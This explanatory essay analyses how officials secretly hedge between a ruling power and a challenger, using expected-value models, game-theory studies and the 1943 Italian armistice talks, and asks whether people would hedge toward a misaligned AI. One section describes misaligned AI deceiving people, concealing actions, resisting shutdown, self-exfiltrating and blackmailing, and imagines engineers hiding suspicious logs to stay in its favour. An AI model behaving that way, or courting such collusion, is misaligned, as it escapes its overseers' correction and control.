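# How officials secretly hedge between an old power and a new one, and whether people would do so toward a misaligned AI

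## What it means to hedge between two powers

Hedging means serving one side in a contest for power while secretly seeking protection or favour from its rival. Ministers, army officers and police chiefs do it when they doubt that their government will last and fear what its successor will do to them. A farmer hedges when he sells part of his harvest months ahead at a fixed price, giving up some profit in a good year to avoid ruin in a bad one. Similarly, an official who secretly contacts the enemy accepts some danger now for a better chance of keeping his post, his property or his life if the enemy wins.

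The incumbent is the power an official serves now, and the challenger is the power that may replace it. Either can be a government, an invading army, a rebel movement or a faction at court. The detection risk is the probability that the incumbent discovers the hedge and punishes the official for it.

Scholars of international relations also describe states as hedging. *Getting hedging right* (Kuik, 2021) defines hedging as seeking insurance when uncertainty and stakes are both high. A hedging state avoids taking sides and pursues opposite measures toward two competing powers so that it has a fallback position. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik, 2026) argues that states do this much as commodity traders, politicians and people in competitive organisations do. Officials hedge for the same reason as states but have more need for secrecy. A small country can openly buy weapons from one great power and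 lease a port to another. An official has already taken a side by holding office, and his government may execute him for dealing with the other power.

### What hedging is not

Take a deputy police chief in a capital that a rebel army is approaching.

- **Loyalty:** he carries the rebels' first letter to his minister within the hour.
- **Fence-sitting** (giving neither side more help than one must, without a secret channel to either): he falls ill on the day of the mass arrests and has no dealings with the rebels at all.
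- **Authorised negotiation:** he meets a rebel envoy because his minister told him to arrange an exchange of prisoners, and he writes up the meeting that night.
- **Being a double agent:** the rebels take him for their spy while his own security service dictates what he tells them.
- **Open defection** (a public change of sides that one cannot take back): he drives across the lines with forty constables and denounces the government on rebel radio.
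- **Hedging:** he goes on arresting rebels, and lets their commander know through a cousin that the commander's brother will not be on Thursday's list.

An official who keeps up the hedge for months and actively deceives at least one side about his dealings with the other is playing a double game. Intelligence officers distinguish this from being a double agent, though people confuse the two in everyday speech. *Observations on the Double Agent*, a once-secret CIA essay by Begoum, defines a double agent as someone who works clandestinely for two intelligence services and withholds significant facts from one of them, usually on the other's instructions. The definition excludes people who "work for themselves". *OSS Double Agent Operations*, a history of American wartime counterintelligence, describes Britain's double-cross programme as the forerunner of the American operations. The programme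 used double agents to neutralise German intelligence operations in Great Britain. Unlike a hedger, who acts on his own initiative, those agents followed British orders.

Someone who starts out working with both sides under orders can end up doing it to look after himself. Begoum describes captured spies who agree under pressure to become double agents and then "change their attitudes with their visas" as they shuttle between the two services.

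An official who has secretly committed to the challenger and spies for it out of conviction is not hedging, because he wants only one side to win, but from outside he may look exactly like a hedger. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas divides defection into noncompliance, informing and switching sides. Both the convinced spy and the hedger inform, which is private and individual, whereas switching sides is usually public. Kalyvas writes that armed groups would rather have partial help from someone who helps nobody else than deal with people who stay neutral or hedge.

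### From a friendly message to sabotage

Hedging covers acts of very different weight. The table puts them in rough order of risk, with a provincial governor as the invented hedger.

| Act | Example | If the incumbent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly message | He sends the rebel leader condolences on his father's death | Embarrassing, but he can plead good manners |
| Silence about an approach | The rebels make him an offer and he does not report it | A breach of duty; he can claim he thought it a joke |
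| Small favours | He frees a rebel's nephew for lack of evidence | One favour can pass as a mistake, ten cannot |
| Information | He warns the rebels of a raid | Treason, and perhaps deaths on his account |
| Promise to act later | He undertakes to open the gates when the rebels arrive | A plot, with accomplices who can testify |
| Sabotage | He ruins the garrison's fuel | Treason, with physical evidence |

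Some of these placements in the table are debatable. Silence looks mild, but a Sandinista officer in Nicaragua, whom Kalyvas quotes, blamed it for deaths: if no one tells him that an armed man is waiting, he walks into the ambush. A promise to act later belongs near the bottom because it makes the official party to a conspiracy and the challenger will one day ask him to keep it, though one could argue for placing it near the top because it requires no immediate action. Some scholars of state hedging would not count a friendly message as hedging if it involved no risk or sacrifice, but under a suspicious government even condolences can be dangerous for an official.

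The number of people who supply information has little effect on the damage it does. In Vietnam, Kalyvas notes, the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a government-controlled hamlet.

People also slide from one act to the next without deciding to. Kalyvas retells the story of a Nicaraguan peasant who wanted no part in the war, met some contra rebels (the Sandinista government's armed opponents) by chance in the forest, and gave them food. He then found it hard to return to being neutral. He became their courier and eventually, under pressure from both the rebels and State Security, a full-time fighter. An official might have more room to stop than a villager with little to bargain with, but anyone who does a first favour gives the other side something to use against him.

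### What a hedger needs

To benefit from hedging, an official needs a channel, cover, proof of good faith and a credible promise. All four are hard to get, partly because securing one can make it harder to secure the others.

A channel is the person or means by which a hedging official and the challenger communicate. Every go-between is a witness whom the incumbent can arrest, bribe or frighten, so neither side can be sure who else is following the conversation. Worse, an envoy who claims to represent the challenger may be working for the incumbent. Begoum describes provocateurs whom one intelligence service sends to another with a false offer to change sides. They often keep a second, hidden way to contact the service that sent them, such as another system of secret writing. A government that distrusts its own officials can use false envoys against them in the same way.

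Cover is an innocent explanation for contact with the enemy. Diplomats, bankers and intelligence officers have cover because their jobs involve meeting awkward people. A double agent, Begoum writes, is in effect "a condoned channel of communication with the enemy", so an intelligence chief who runs one can explain away a great many meetings. Karl Wolff, the SS general who talked secretly with the American intelligence officer Allen Dulles in 1945, could account for odd contacts more easily than a finance ministry clerk could. But if a cover story can persuade the incumbent that the official met the enemy on the incumbent's behalf, it can persuade the enemy of the same thing.

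The hedger must therefore prove his good faith through a sacrifice that shows he is sincere and able to deliver. Begoum calls volunteers "tricky customers" who may always be a provocation, but grants that some of the CIA's best operations began with them. Even a genuine secret doesn't prove sincerity because, according to Begoum, the Soviet services would give away real information to make a double agent believable. So the hedger must hand over something the incumbent would never have released on purpose, which is the kind of betrayal the incumbent would kill him for.

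Begoum's checklist for a candidate further strains the hedger's relationship with the challenger. It includes whether the adversary still trusts him and whether he has "stayability", the ability to keep both his access and his nerve. A challenger who applies these tests wants an official who is in good standing with the incumbent and must therefore keep doing the incumbent's work, including the part that hurts the challenger. But a hedger, who has taken care to avoid ruin with either side, is harder to trust than someone who cannot return to the incumbent. The Earl of Carlisle, a British envoy to America in 1778, thought that the only friends Britain was likely to have there were those "who are absolutely ruined for us".

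That leaves the credible promise, an offer of reward or safety that the official has reason to think the challenger will keep. He does his part before the victory and collects after it, when the challenger no longer needs him. No court will enforce the bargain. The envoy who made it may have lacked the authority, or may have lost his own job by then, and the official cannot publish the terms in advance to hold anyone to them. The challenger also has evidence of his treason and can use it to threaten him instead of keeping the promise. Begoum recommends something close to this as a way to end a double-agent operation. The double agent tells the hostile officer who has been running him how long the deception has lasted, points out that the officer's reputation at headquarters will be ruined, and suggests that the officer switch sides to protect himself.

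### A challenger that is not human

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly but also includes conflict with the intentions of society more broadly. It lists providing false information, concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown as examples of what such a system might do. Experts disagree widely about whether AI systems could ever escape human control altogether. Some consider this implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation, self-exfiltration (a system copying itself beyond its developers' control) and blackmail as possible early warnings that researchers have seen in controlled experiments.

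People disagree about whether an AI system can have goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, one participant attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. According to another comment, a subtask that a system sets itself is an AI goal, even if it serves a larger human purpose. People try to placate whatever may come to decide their fate, so someone deciding whether to hedge could leave this question open for a while. He would need an answer, though, before relying on the system to keep a promise.

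The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who might want to reduce human control over AI, out of malice or because they believe it is right, and adds that their number is very uncertain. Such people would be partisans of a misaligned AI rather than hedgers. A hedger might be, for example, an engineer or a minister who would much prefer humans to stay in charge but doubts that they will, and so leaves a suspicious log unreported, just in case. If there were many hedgers, the human side could weaken badly before any public defection alerted people to the problem.

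### Why hedging is hard to observe

An official who hedges and the challenger he deals with both want to keep it secret. If the incumbent survives and suspects nothing, the official keeps his post and destroys the evidence. If the incumbent catches him, the case ends up in a court file. Court files therefore overrepresent officials who were clumsy or unlucky, and they include some innocent people whom a frightened government accused. If the challenger wins, people who sat out the war claim to have secretly helped the victors, and few others can contradict them. The same doubt applies to the contacts with the other side that reporters have attributed to Venezuelan officials.

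Observers make this worse, as Kalyvas points out, by attributing victories to popular support and defeats to the lack of it. After the Second World War, Gaullists and Communists both encouraged the belief that nearly all the French had resisted the German occupation. Kalyvas cites a count of letters from the Montpellier region in December 1943, which the collaborating Vichy government had opened and read. Of 4,352 that mentioned acts Vichy listed as terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Writers who suspected censorship had good reason to sound hostile, so the real split was probably less lopsided, but it was still far from unanimous resistance.

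Even people who were there at the time may not be able to tell who was hedging. Kalyvas quotes an account of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a farmer could sit at an antigovernment rally at midnight while a Communist cadre watched, then send his children to the government's new school in the morning and vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers actively supported the revolution. The village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-Communists. Both sides may have counted honestly, but we can't tell from either figure what the farmer wanted or whether he had a private arrangement with anyone.

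Motives are even harder to determine. Kalyvas, in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, cites the historian Alfred McCoy's research on Iloilo, in the Philippines, where assassins killed eight prominent men in 1942, during the Japanese occupation. McCoy traced all eight killings to prewar electoral feuds between town factions, which kept fighting each other under labels such as "guerrilla" and "collaborator". People who seem to be choosing the side they expect to win the war may instead be acting against a local rival.

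No single kind of evidence avoids all of these problems. Formal models can show when hedging would benefit someone, given certain assumptions, but not whether anyone does it. Wartime archives contain what officials wrote before they knew how the war would end, sometimes from both sides of the same conversation, but only where someone kept a record and it survived. Purge trials and press investigations are better evidence of what accusers and informants wanted people to believe than of what the accused did. Studies of insurgencies can compare many local cases and follow the same people through changes of control, but they rely on memories and on witnesses with a stake in the story. Court statistics and betting experiments give researchers cases they can count, but judges rule in public and bettors risk only money. Surveys and recorded incidents can show how people treat AI systems today, but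 this is only indirect evidence of how they would treat one they expected to win.

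## Formal models: when hedging beats loyalty and open defection

An official who fears that his government will fall can stay loyal, hedge or defect openly. A simple expected-value model shows when each choice serves him best. It uses p, the probability that the challenger wins, and d, the probability that the official's hedging is discovered. Each outcome has an invented payoff, on a scale where 10 is a secure career and −50 is execution.

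| Choice | Incumbent survives | Challenger wins |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 10 | −20 |
| Hedging, undetected | 10 | 2 |
| Hedging, detected | −50 | −50 |
| Open defection | −50 | 8 |

The loyalist loses his post, and perhaps his freedom, if the challenger wins. An uncaught hedger keeps his career if the incumbent wins and gets something modest, such as a quiet pension, if the challenger wins. If the incumbent catches a hedger, it kills him before the war ends, so his payoff is −50 whoever wins. An open defector does better than a hedger if the challenger wins, because the challenger can show him off as a convert, but he dies if the incumbent wins.

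Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives the expected value of each choice:

- **Loyalty:** 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p
- **Hedging:** (1 − d)(10 − 8p) − 50d
- **Open defection:** 8p − 50(1 − p) = 58p − 50

Suppose the challenger has a 40 percent chance of winning and the detection risk is 5 percent. Loyalty is worth −2, hedging about 4 and open defection about −27, so the official should hedge. If better secret police raise the detection risk to 20 percent, the value of hedging falls to about −4.6 and he should stay loyal, even though the challenger's chance of winning hasn't changed.

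| Detection risk | Loyalty is best when p is | Hedging is best when p is | Open defection is best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | below 13% | 13% to 87% | above 87% |
| 20% | below 51% | 51% to 75% | above 75% |
| above 27.5% | below 68% | never | above 68% |

When the risk of detection is low, an official has good reason to hedge if the incumbent he serves has at least a one-in-seven chance of falling. Hedging leaves him 3 points worse off than loyalty if the incumbent is certain to survive, but if the incumbent falls, an undetected hedger ends up 22 points better off than a loyalist. Open defection offers a slightly larger reward than hedging, but the official has to be nearly sure who will win before it is worth risking his life. Once the detection risk passes 27.5 percent, he does better to pick a side than to hedge.

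The exact percentages are not very reliable. A real official has to guess both probabilities from rumours and a press his own government may control, and different payoffs or a troubled conscience would change every threshold. If the shame of dealing with the enemy lowers his payoff by 5 points whatever happens, he should not hedge at a 5 percent detection risk until the challenger's chances reach about 36 percent.

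Now suppose the challenger keeps its promise to hedgers only half the time and otherwise gives them the loyalists' payoff of −20. An undetected hedger then gets −9 on average if the challenger wins. At a 5 percent detection risk, hedging beats loyalty only when the challenger's chance of winning reaches 25 percent, and open defection beats hedging when it reaches 75 percent. Once the detection risk passes about 16 percent, hedging is never the best choice. This assumes that the challenger still rewards open defectors in full, perhaps because cheating them would be publicly embarrassing.

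### Repeated contact and the value of waiting

Hedging usually takes more than one meeting. If each contact independently carries a 2 percent chance of discovery, the chance that the incumbent discovers at least one of n contacts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 18 percent after ten contacts and nearly 28 percent after sixteen, which is too high for hedging to be worthwhile under the first set of payoffs.

In practice, the risks of separate contacts aren't independent. A courier who has crossed the lines ten times may be very good at it, or the police may be following him to see whom he meets. An official who stops making contact is still in danger, because the courier could be arrested a year later and talk.

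An official who has already survived ten contacts should ignore the risk he has already taken and consider only what he would gain from an eleventh. Suppose the challenger has a 40 percent chance of winning, he thinks there is a 50 percent chance it would keep its promise to him, and another contact adds a 2 percent risk. The contact is worth making only if it raises the chance that the challenger keeps its promise by about 12 percentage points. Another exchange of compliments would not do that, but a meeting with someone senior enough to bind the challenger might.

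Waiting avoids some of this risk and gives the official time to learn more. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and a battle next month will leave the challenger with either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of eventually winning, each equally likely. With a detection risk of 5 percent, hedging now is worth 3.2, which is more than either loyalty or open defection. But he can stay loyal for the month and then choose. Continued loyalty is worth 7 if the incumbent wins the battle, and open defection is worth 2.2 if it loses, for an average of 4.6, so he should wait.

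That calculation assumes he can still change sides after the battle on the same terms. But a challenger close to victory needs him less. If it would then give an open defector only 4 and a hedger nothing, waiting is worth 2.8 and he should hedge now. A challenger can therefore push a hesitant official to decide sooner by making an offer that expires before the battle. The official can send a friendly message that risks little and keeps the conversation open until he knows more.

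In *La Cordata*, Dessein and Garicano (2025) study a similar decision in election campaigns. Two teams compete for a winner-take-all prize, and news about the likely result arrives partway through. Talented followers, who have better opportunities elsewhere, quit when the news is bad enough. The better the news predicts the result, the more a leader gains from choosing less talented followers who will stay.

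One of their examples is the French politician Bruno Le Maire, who left François Fillon's presidential campaign in 2017 when Fillon refused to withdraw while under investigation. Emmanuel Macron won and made Le Maire finance minister. The case illustrates how people time an exit, but Le Maire announced his on Twitter and risked, at worst, his career. An official whose government shoots deserters has far more reason to keep his exit secret.

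### Why able ministers are dangerous

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a dictator who may face an outside enemy and who chooses a minister, the vizier, who may later betray him. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. As Dessein and Garicano point out, competence in the model means better information. A competent vizier can recognise when the dictator is weak, and so is more likely to betray him.

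In an example using the invented payoffs, a dictator's police are good enough to make hedging pointless. Half the plots against him have a 90 percent chance of success and half have a 10 percent chance. A minister who can't tell them apart assumes every plot has a 50 percent chance. Loyalty is then worth −5 to him and joining the plot −21, so he always stays loyal. An abler minister can tell them apart, so he stays loyal when the plot is weak and joins when it is strong. The dictator gets better advice from him in ordinary times but loses his support when a plot is likely to succeed.

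In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator who is weak compared with his enemy is more likely to choose a less competent vizier. The vizier in their model cannot hedge. If he could, and the detection risk were only 5 percent, a less competent minister who gives every plot even odds should hedge every time, because hedging is worth 3.2 to him and loyalty −5. An abler minister doesn't need to hedge, because he can tell how strong a plot is. He stays loyal against weak plots and openly joins strong ones. A ruler who appoints ministers who judge his prospects poorly might therefore suffer fewer betrayals in a crisis but more secret hedging before it.

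A later dynamic model by Egorov and Sonin adds repression. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises the stakes for him, which leads him to put more weight on loyalty than on competence. Bad decisions and repression then reinforce each other.

There is some evidence that dictators choose subordinates this way. Dessein and Garicano cite Bai and Zhou (2019), who found that Mao Zedong replaced competent members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee with mediocre ones during the Cultural Revolution. Education and military rank reduced a member's chance of keeping his seat. That fits the model, but Mao may have feared that high-ranking officers would take his place, which is a different danger from an official helping an outside enemy. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the right-hand man can try to become the ruler. The education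 result may also reflect the Cultural Revolution's general hostility to educated people.

*Dictators and Their Viziers* presents what one of its two authors called a "toy model" in The Moscow Times (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013). He compared it to the models that school physics courses use to show the parts of an atom. Such models give a rough idea of how things work, he wrote, but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The expected-value model above is even simpler.

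*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models loyalty as a matter of degree. In each period, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. According to Dessein and Garicano's summary, less competent subordinates work harder to defend the dictator because they have more to lose if he falls.

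People whom any government would employ have less to lose if the incumbent falls, which may give them less reason to hedge. Suppose an able engineer's payoff after the incumbent falls is −5 instead of −20. At a 5 percent detection risk, hedging beats loyalty for him only when the challenger's chance of winning reaches about 41 percent. He may do so little to save the government that he looks like a fence-sitter, and still have no reason to risk being caught with a secret channel.

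Armies can be in the same position. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent militaries mainly because they often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little motive to save the ruler. They can betray him just by not stopping an uprising. But a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite gives even a competent army a reason to fight. Officers would be unlikely to believe such a movement's offer of safety, so they would have little to gain by hedging.

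### Why a winner might not pay

A winner is tempted not to reward help it has already received. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson treats this temptation as a central problem for anyone seeking power.

His model is set on an island that yields a steady income, R, to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate λ. To win a battle, a leader needs captains, and each captain bears a cost c for fighting. If the leader has n captains and his rival has m, his chance of winning is nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ), where s measures how much a larger force helps. A captain expects his reward only if his side wins, and he values a later payment less than an earlier one, at a discount rate δ. He will fight only if the leader promises him an income of at least

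c(δ + λ) ÷ (the chance of winning).

In Myerson's worked example, the ruler's income (R) is 90, a captain's cost of fighting a battle (c) is 5, challengers arrive at a rate (λ) of 0.2, and the discount rate (δ) is 0.05. When each side has 30 captains and an even chance of winning, each captain needs an income of 2.5 to be willing to fight for the ruler. Together they take 75 of the ruler's 90, or 83 percent.

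A ruler who has just won can do much better by breaking his promise to pay his captains. Keeping everything until the next challenger defeats him has an expected present value of 360, compared with at most 108.6 if he pays them and keeps their support. The threat of desertion in the next battle is therefore too weak to make him pay. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him unless they can depose him as soon as he cheats.

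In Myerson's model, a ruler can make his promises to his captains believable by accepting a court strong enough to bring him down. If the captains meet there regularly, each can learn that the ruler has cheated one of the others, even if the only sign is that the man has stopped coming. In Myerson's example, a leader whose captains cannot communicate cannot raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains. If his captains can communicate but cannot remove him, the limit is about 16. A leader whose court can remove him can recruit 30 captains against a rival with 30.

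A secret hedger is not a member of this court. His fellow officials don't know that the challenger owes him anything, and the challenger's old supporters may be glad to see him cheated, since that leaves more for them. He is in roughly the same position as a captain who deals alone with an absolute ruler, except that the ruler may need the captain for the next battle, while the challenger may have no use for the hedger once the old government has fallen.

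The winner could still have several reasons to reward those who helped it, the most obvious being its reputation. Myerson gives the example of Cyrus the Great, who, in the Greek writer Xenophon's account, established himself as a leader by rewarding his captains generously after victory. A challenger with more cities to take has a reason to reward the first governor who helps it, provided that the other governors hear about it. Secrecy makes that harder, although the challenger can reveal the governor's help once the city has fallen. At the last city, this incentive disappears because there are no other governors left to win over.

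A hedger can also be safe if the new government still needs what he knows, such as how to run the railways or which informers were real. This protects him only until the government trains a replacement, so he might sensibly be slow to write anything down.

Payment in advance avoids part of the problem. In one version of Myerson's model, an absolute leader wins a new captain's confidence by paying him, before the battle, an amount equal to his income over the average wait for the next challenger. With an income of 2.5 and challengers arriving at a rate of 0.2, that is 12.5. The payment is costly enough to show that the leader hasn't hired more captains than he will want to keep. A challenger could pay a hedger in advance with money in a foreign bank or safe passage for his children. But either could expose the hedger to the incumbent, and the challenger risks him taking the payment and doing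 nothing.

Some officials protect themselves by holding hostages, in a broad sense. A governor with captured rebel commanders in his prison can release them a few at a time as the rebels keep their promises. He might also give a lawyer abroad documents that would embarrass the new rulers. But the prisoners protect him only while he holds them, and the documents only while the new rulers care about being embarrassed.

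The political scientist Anne Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, which empowers the leader's potential rivals and limits the leader's control over power and resources. This suggests that command of a garrison is worth more to a hedger than a written guarantee. But a cautious challenger would be very reluctant to leave that command with someone who has already betrayed one government.

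A challenger's threats to punish people who refuse to help are no easier to believe than its promises. Once it has won, it gains nothing directly by punishing them, because punishment cannot change what they did. Critics raise the same objection to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who did not help create it. A challenger that has more enemies to frighten may still carry out its threats to maintain its reputation.

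### When many people choose at once

The expected-value model treats the challenger's chance of winning as fixed, but that chance depends partly on what officials do. In Myerson's worked example, a leader with fewer than about 6.24 captains against a rival with 30 could not pay them enough to justify the risk, even if he gave them his entire income. Each captain will fight only if he expects enough others to fight too, so it can be rational for all of them to support the leader or for none to.

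When a minister openly joins the rebels, other officials see it, and it becomes safer for the next one to follow. Secret hedging gives no such signal, so a government could look solid while most of its officials have made private arrangements with the rebels. If those officials also warn the rebels of raids or free their prisoners, the rebels' chances rise without anyone quite knowing why. The hedgers may then bring about the defeat they were insuring themselves against, even though each favour was too small to matter by itself.

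Zhukov (2013), in *An Epidemic Model of Violence and Public Support in Civil War*, models how a government and insurgents behave when they do not know how civilians will respond to them. Each side chooses high or low violence, aiming to win the largest possible share of active support. Civilians want to avoid harm. They can "balance" by cooperating more with whichever side harms them less, or "bandwagon" by cooperating more with whichever side harms them more.

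Violence in the model is meant for the enemy's supporters, but some of it hits neutral civilians by mistake. How much depends on θ, a side's control of the territory, which runs from 0 to 1. The government hits its intended targets with a share θ_G of its violence and civilians with the rest. The rate at which civilians join the insurgents is

μ_I = β(1 − θ_G)ρ_G + (1 − β)(1 − θ_I)ρ_I

Here ρ is 1 if a side uses high violence and 0 if it uses low violence, and β is 1 if civilians balance and 0 if they bandwagon. The formula for joining the government is the same with the two sides swapped. Support then spreads like an infection, through contact between civilians and existing supporters, and one side can drive the other out.

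Suppose the two sides control the area equally and only the government is violent. If civilians balance, they join the insurgents at a rate of 0.5 and the government at a rate of 0, so the insurgents win. If they bandwagon, the rates are reversed and the government wins. Terror is therefore the better strategy when civilians bandwagon, but restraint is better when they balance.

When both armed sides can see which strategy civilians have chosen, civilians do best by balancing. Both sides then hold back because each knows that violence would drive people to its enemy. But this peace is fragile when none of the players can observe the others' choices. If control is evenly divided, both sides hold back when they think civilians are more likely to balance than to bandwagon. When they think the opposite, both turn violent, even if civilians would have rewarded restraint.

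Unequal control changes which side uses violence. Where the government is stronger but not fully in control, the weaker insurgents have more to gain from terror if civilians bandwagon. Where the government has complete control, its violence hits only its intended targets and loses it no support, so it can be as violent as it likes. Kalyvas, by contrast, expects most selective violence to come from the stronger side in places where its control is incomplete.

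In Zhukov's explanation of why anyone would bandwagon, the harm has already happened by the time civilians respond to it, so an individual who balances suffers just as much as one who bandwagons. Civilians' collective choices affect only what the armed sides do next.

He also ran a simulation with 50 players of each type, in which unsuccessful players copied successful ones over 10,000 generations. With control evenly divided, both armed sides soon settled on low violence. But as long as they stayed peaceful, civilians lost nothing by bandwagoning, and the number of bandwagoners drifted upwards. After about 2,500 generations there were enough of them to make terror an advantageous strategy. By about generation 3,000 both sides had turned violent, and such violent periods could last thousands of generations. On a scale from −1 for the worst harm to 0 for none, civilians averaged −0.458 with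 control evenly divided, −0.244 when the government had three-quarters control and −0.099 when it had complete control.

Civilians in this model can be neutral, support the insurgents or support the government, but they cannot keep an arrangement with both sides, as the farmer in Hiep Hoa may have done. The hidden choice is also how a whole population reacts to violence, rather than one official's secret dealings. Still, widespread hedging would plausibly make the problem worse. If villagers give grain to one side and information to the other, a commander who sees only the grain may conclude that his terror is working.

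Zhukov compared his results with the Soviet campaign against Ukrainian nationalist insurgents between 1943 and 1950, using records of 7,132 incidents from Soviet secret police archives. In 1943, when Soviet partisans and the nationalists were roughly equal, neither side used much selective violence in most districts. From 1944 to 1947, when Soviet control was incomplete, the insurgents were more violent than the Soviets, and 74 percent of their attacks were on civilians. As the Soviets consolidated control, they became the more violent side. In autumn 1947 they deported 76,192 people from insurgents' families.

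The order of these phases fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. For example, the Soviet state had more men and police to spare once the war with Germany was over, regardless of what Ukrainian villagers thought of it. Zhukov also has to infer the villagers' strategy from indirect signs. One is that the share of insurgents who surrendered voluntarily, rather than being killed or captured, fell from 32 percent in 1945 to 16 percent in 1946. He takes this as a sign that terror was working, but the insurgents who most wanted to surrender may already have done so. Another sign is a secret police report from March 1946 that villagers had begun to help Soviet forces find insurgents, but its writers had no way of knowing how many of these villagers were still feeding the insurgents.

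## Wartime archives: the Italian government between Germany and the Allies, 1943

In the summer of 1943 the Italian government dealt secretly with the Allies while claiming to stand by Germany. Italy had fought beside Germany since 1940, but by July Allied troops were in Sicily. On 25 July King Victor Emmanuel III removed the dictator Benito Mussolini and made Marshal Pietro Badoglio head of government. Badoglio announced at once that the war would continue. On 8 September, forty-five days later, he announced an armistice with the Allies.

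The Allies were the challenger and Germany was the incumbent, because its troops were already in Italy and could punish a betrayal. The US Army's official history (Center of Military History, 1993) draws on Italian, German and Allied records, so readers can compare what Italian leaders told each side in the same week.

| Date | To the Germans | To the Allies |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 August | The foreign minister denies having talked to the British or Americans | A diplomat in Lisbon tells the British ambassador where the German divisions are |
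| 15 August | The army chief of staff discusses the joint defence of Italy | A general in Madrid offers to join the war against Germany |
| 3 September | Badoglio welcomes a German proposal to reorganise the command in Italy | The same general signs the armistice |

According to *Dissolution of the Rome-Berlin Axis*, a chapter of the official history, Badoglio at first hoped that Italy and Germany would make peace together, and did not plan to change sides. He proposed a meeting between Hitler and the King, but Hitler put him off. The Italian military attaché who delivered the proposal on 30 July did not dare reach for his handkerchief, because he felt that three of Hitler's men had their hands on revolvers in their pockets.

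Hitler was deceiving the Italians too. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in southern Italy, believed Badoglio, and Hitler let him keep reassuring Rome while German headquarters prepared to seize the country. The plan, Operation ACHSE, was complete by 1 August, before the first Italian envoy reached the Allies.

### D'Ajeta in Lisbon

On 31 July the King's council decided to seek a separate armistice. The new foreign minister, Raffaele Guariglia, had already tried to reach London through the British minister at the Vatican, but both the Italians and the Germans had broken the British minister's code. Guariglia turned instead to Blasco Lanza d'Ajeta, a mid-ranking diplomat whose transfer to Lisbon was unlikely to attract German attention. People in Roman society noticed the transfer and decided that he was rescuing the jewels of Mussolini's daughter, Countess Ciano.

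On 4 August, d'Ajeta gave the British ambassador, Ronald Campbell, the name, strength and location of every German unit in Italy as proof of good faith. General Giuseppe Castellano, who worked for the chief of the armed forces, Vittorio Ambrosio, had drilled him to recite them from memory.

In *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*, Churchill passed on d'Ajeta's explanation that the King and Badoglio wanted peace but had to make a show of fighting on. Guariglia would soon meet the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, and they would reaffirm the alliance, but as "only pretence". D'Ajeta hoped the Allies would not heap abuse on the King and Badoglio, although a little would help them keep up the pretence. Eden (1943), in *The British Foreign Secretary (Eden) to President Roosevelt*, forwarded the military details, including a German armoured division in Calabria, another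 just outside Rome, and a report of 150,000 men massing around Innsbruck, north of the Brenner Pass.

A loyal ally would hardly have given this information away, and doing so gained Italy almost nothing. Churchill saw the approach as a plea for the Allies to save Italy from the Germans and from itself. According to *The QUADRANT Conference and the Quebec Memorandum*, General Dwight Eisenhower, who was planning the invasion of Italy, learned nothing of d'Ajeta's mission because diplomatic and military messages travelled through separate channels. Another diplomat, Alberto Berio, approached the British in Tangier on 5 August and offered to negotiate. Eight days later, the British answered that Italy must surrender unconditionally and that the Allies would then state their terms.

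Accounts of the Lisbon meeting differ slightly. In the official history, which relies partly on Guariglia's postwar memoirs, d'Ajeta said Italy wanted to negotiate. Churchill told Roosevelt at the time that d'Ajeta had never mentioned peace terms. Both accounts could be right, since an envoy can ask for talks without discussing terms, but Guariglia had an obvious reason to remember a firm offer.

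### The Germans move in

On 31 July Italian troops stopped the German 44th Infantry Division at the Brenner Pass. Badoglio, who still hoped for a joint peace, insisted that Ambrosio avoid a battle. The next day the Italians let the division in, and other divisions followed.

Guariglia met Ribbentrop on 6 August at Tarvis, near the border. Ribbentrop asked him directly whether he had talked with the British or Americans. Guariglia said no and admitted only to speaking with the Turkish foreign minister. He left out that he had asked the minister to tell the Allies that Italy must change course. According to *Evacuation*, both delegations made solemn statements they did not mean, and each knew the other was insincere.

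About 30,000 German soldiers had crossed the Brenner by 7 August. On 15 August Castellano told the British that there were thirteen German divisions in Italy. At the end of the month General Harold Alexander, who was to command the invasion on the ground, estimated nineteen German divisions and sixteen Italian. His later despatch in The London Gazette (1950) implies sixteen to eighteen German divisions, with six from Naples southwards and ten to twelve elsewhere in the country. Four of these divisions had retreated from Sicily, so not all of the increase came over the Alps.

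### Castellano's journey

On 10 August the King agreed to send another representative to the Allies, but refused to give him credentials or written instructions. Badoglio decided to send a soldier. Castellano left Rome two days later, posing as Signor Raimondi of the Ministry of Exchange and Currency. He travelled with a party of officials who were going to Lisbon to meet the Italian ambassador to Chile, who was coming home by ship. In Madrid, while the others were at the Prado, he went to the British embassy. He told the ambassador there that Italy would accept unconditional surrender if it could join the Allies in fighting the Germans.

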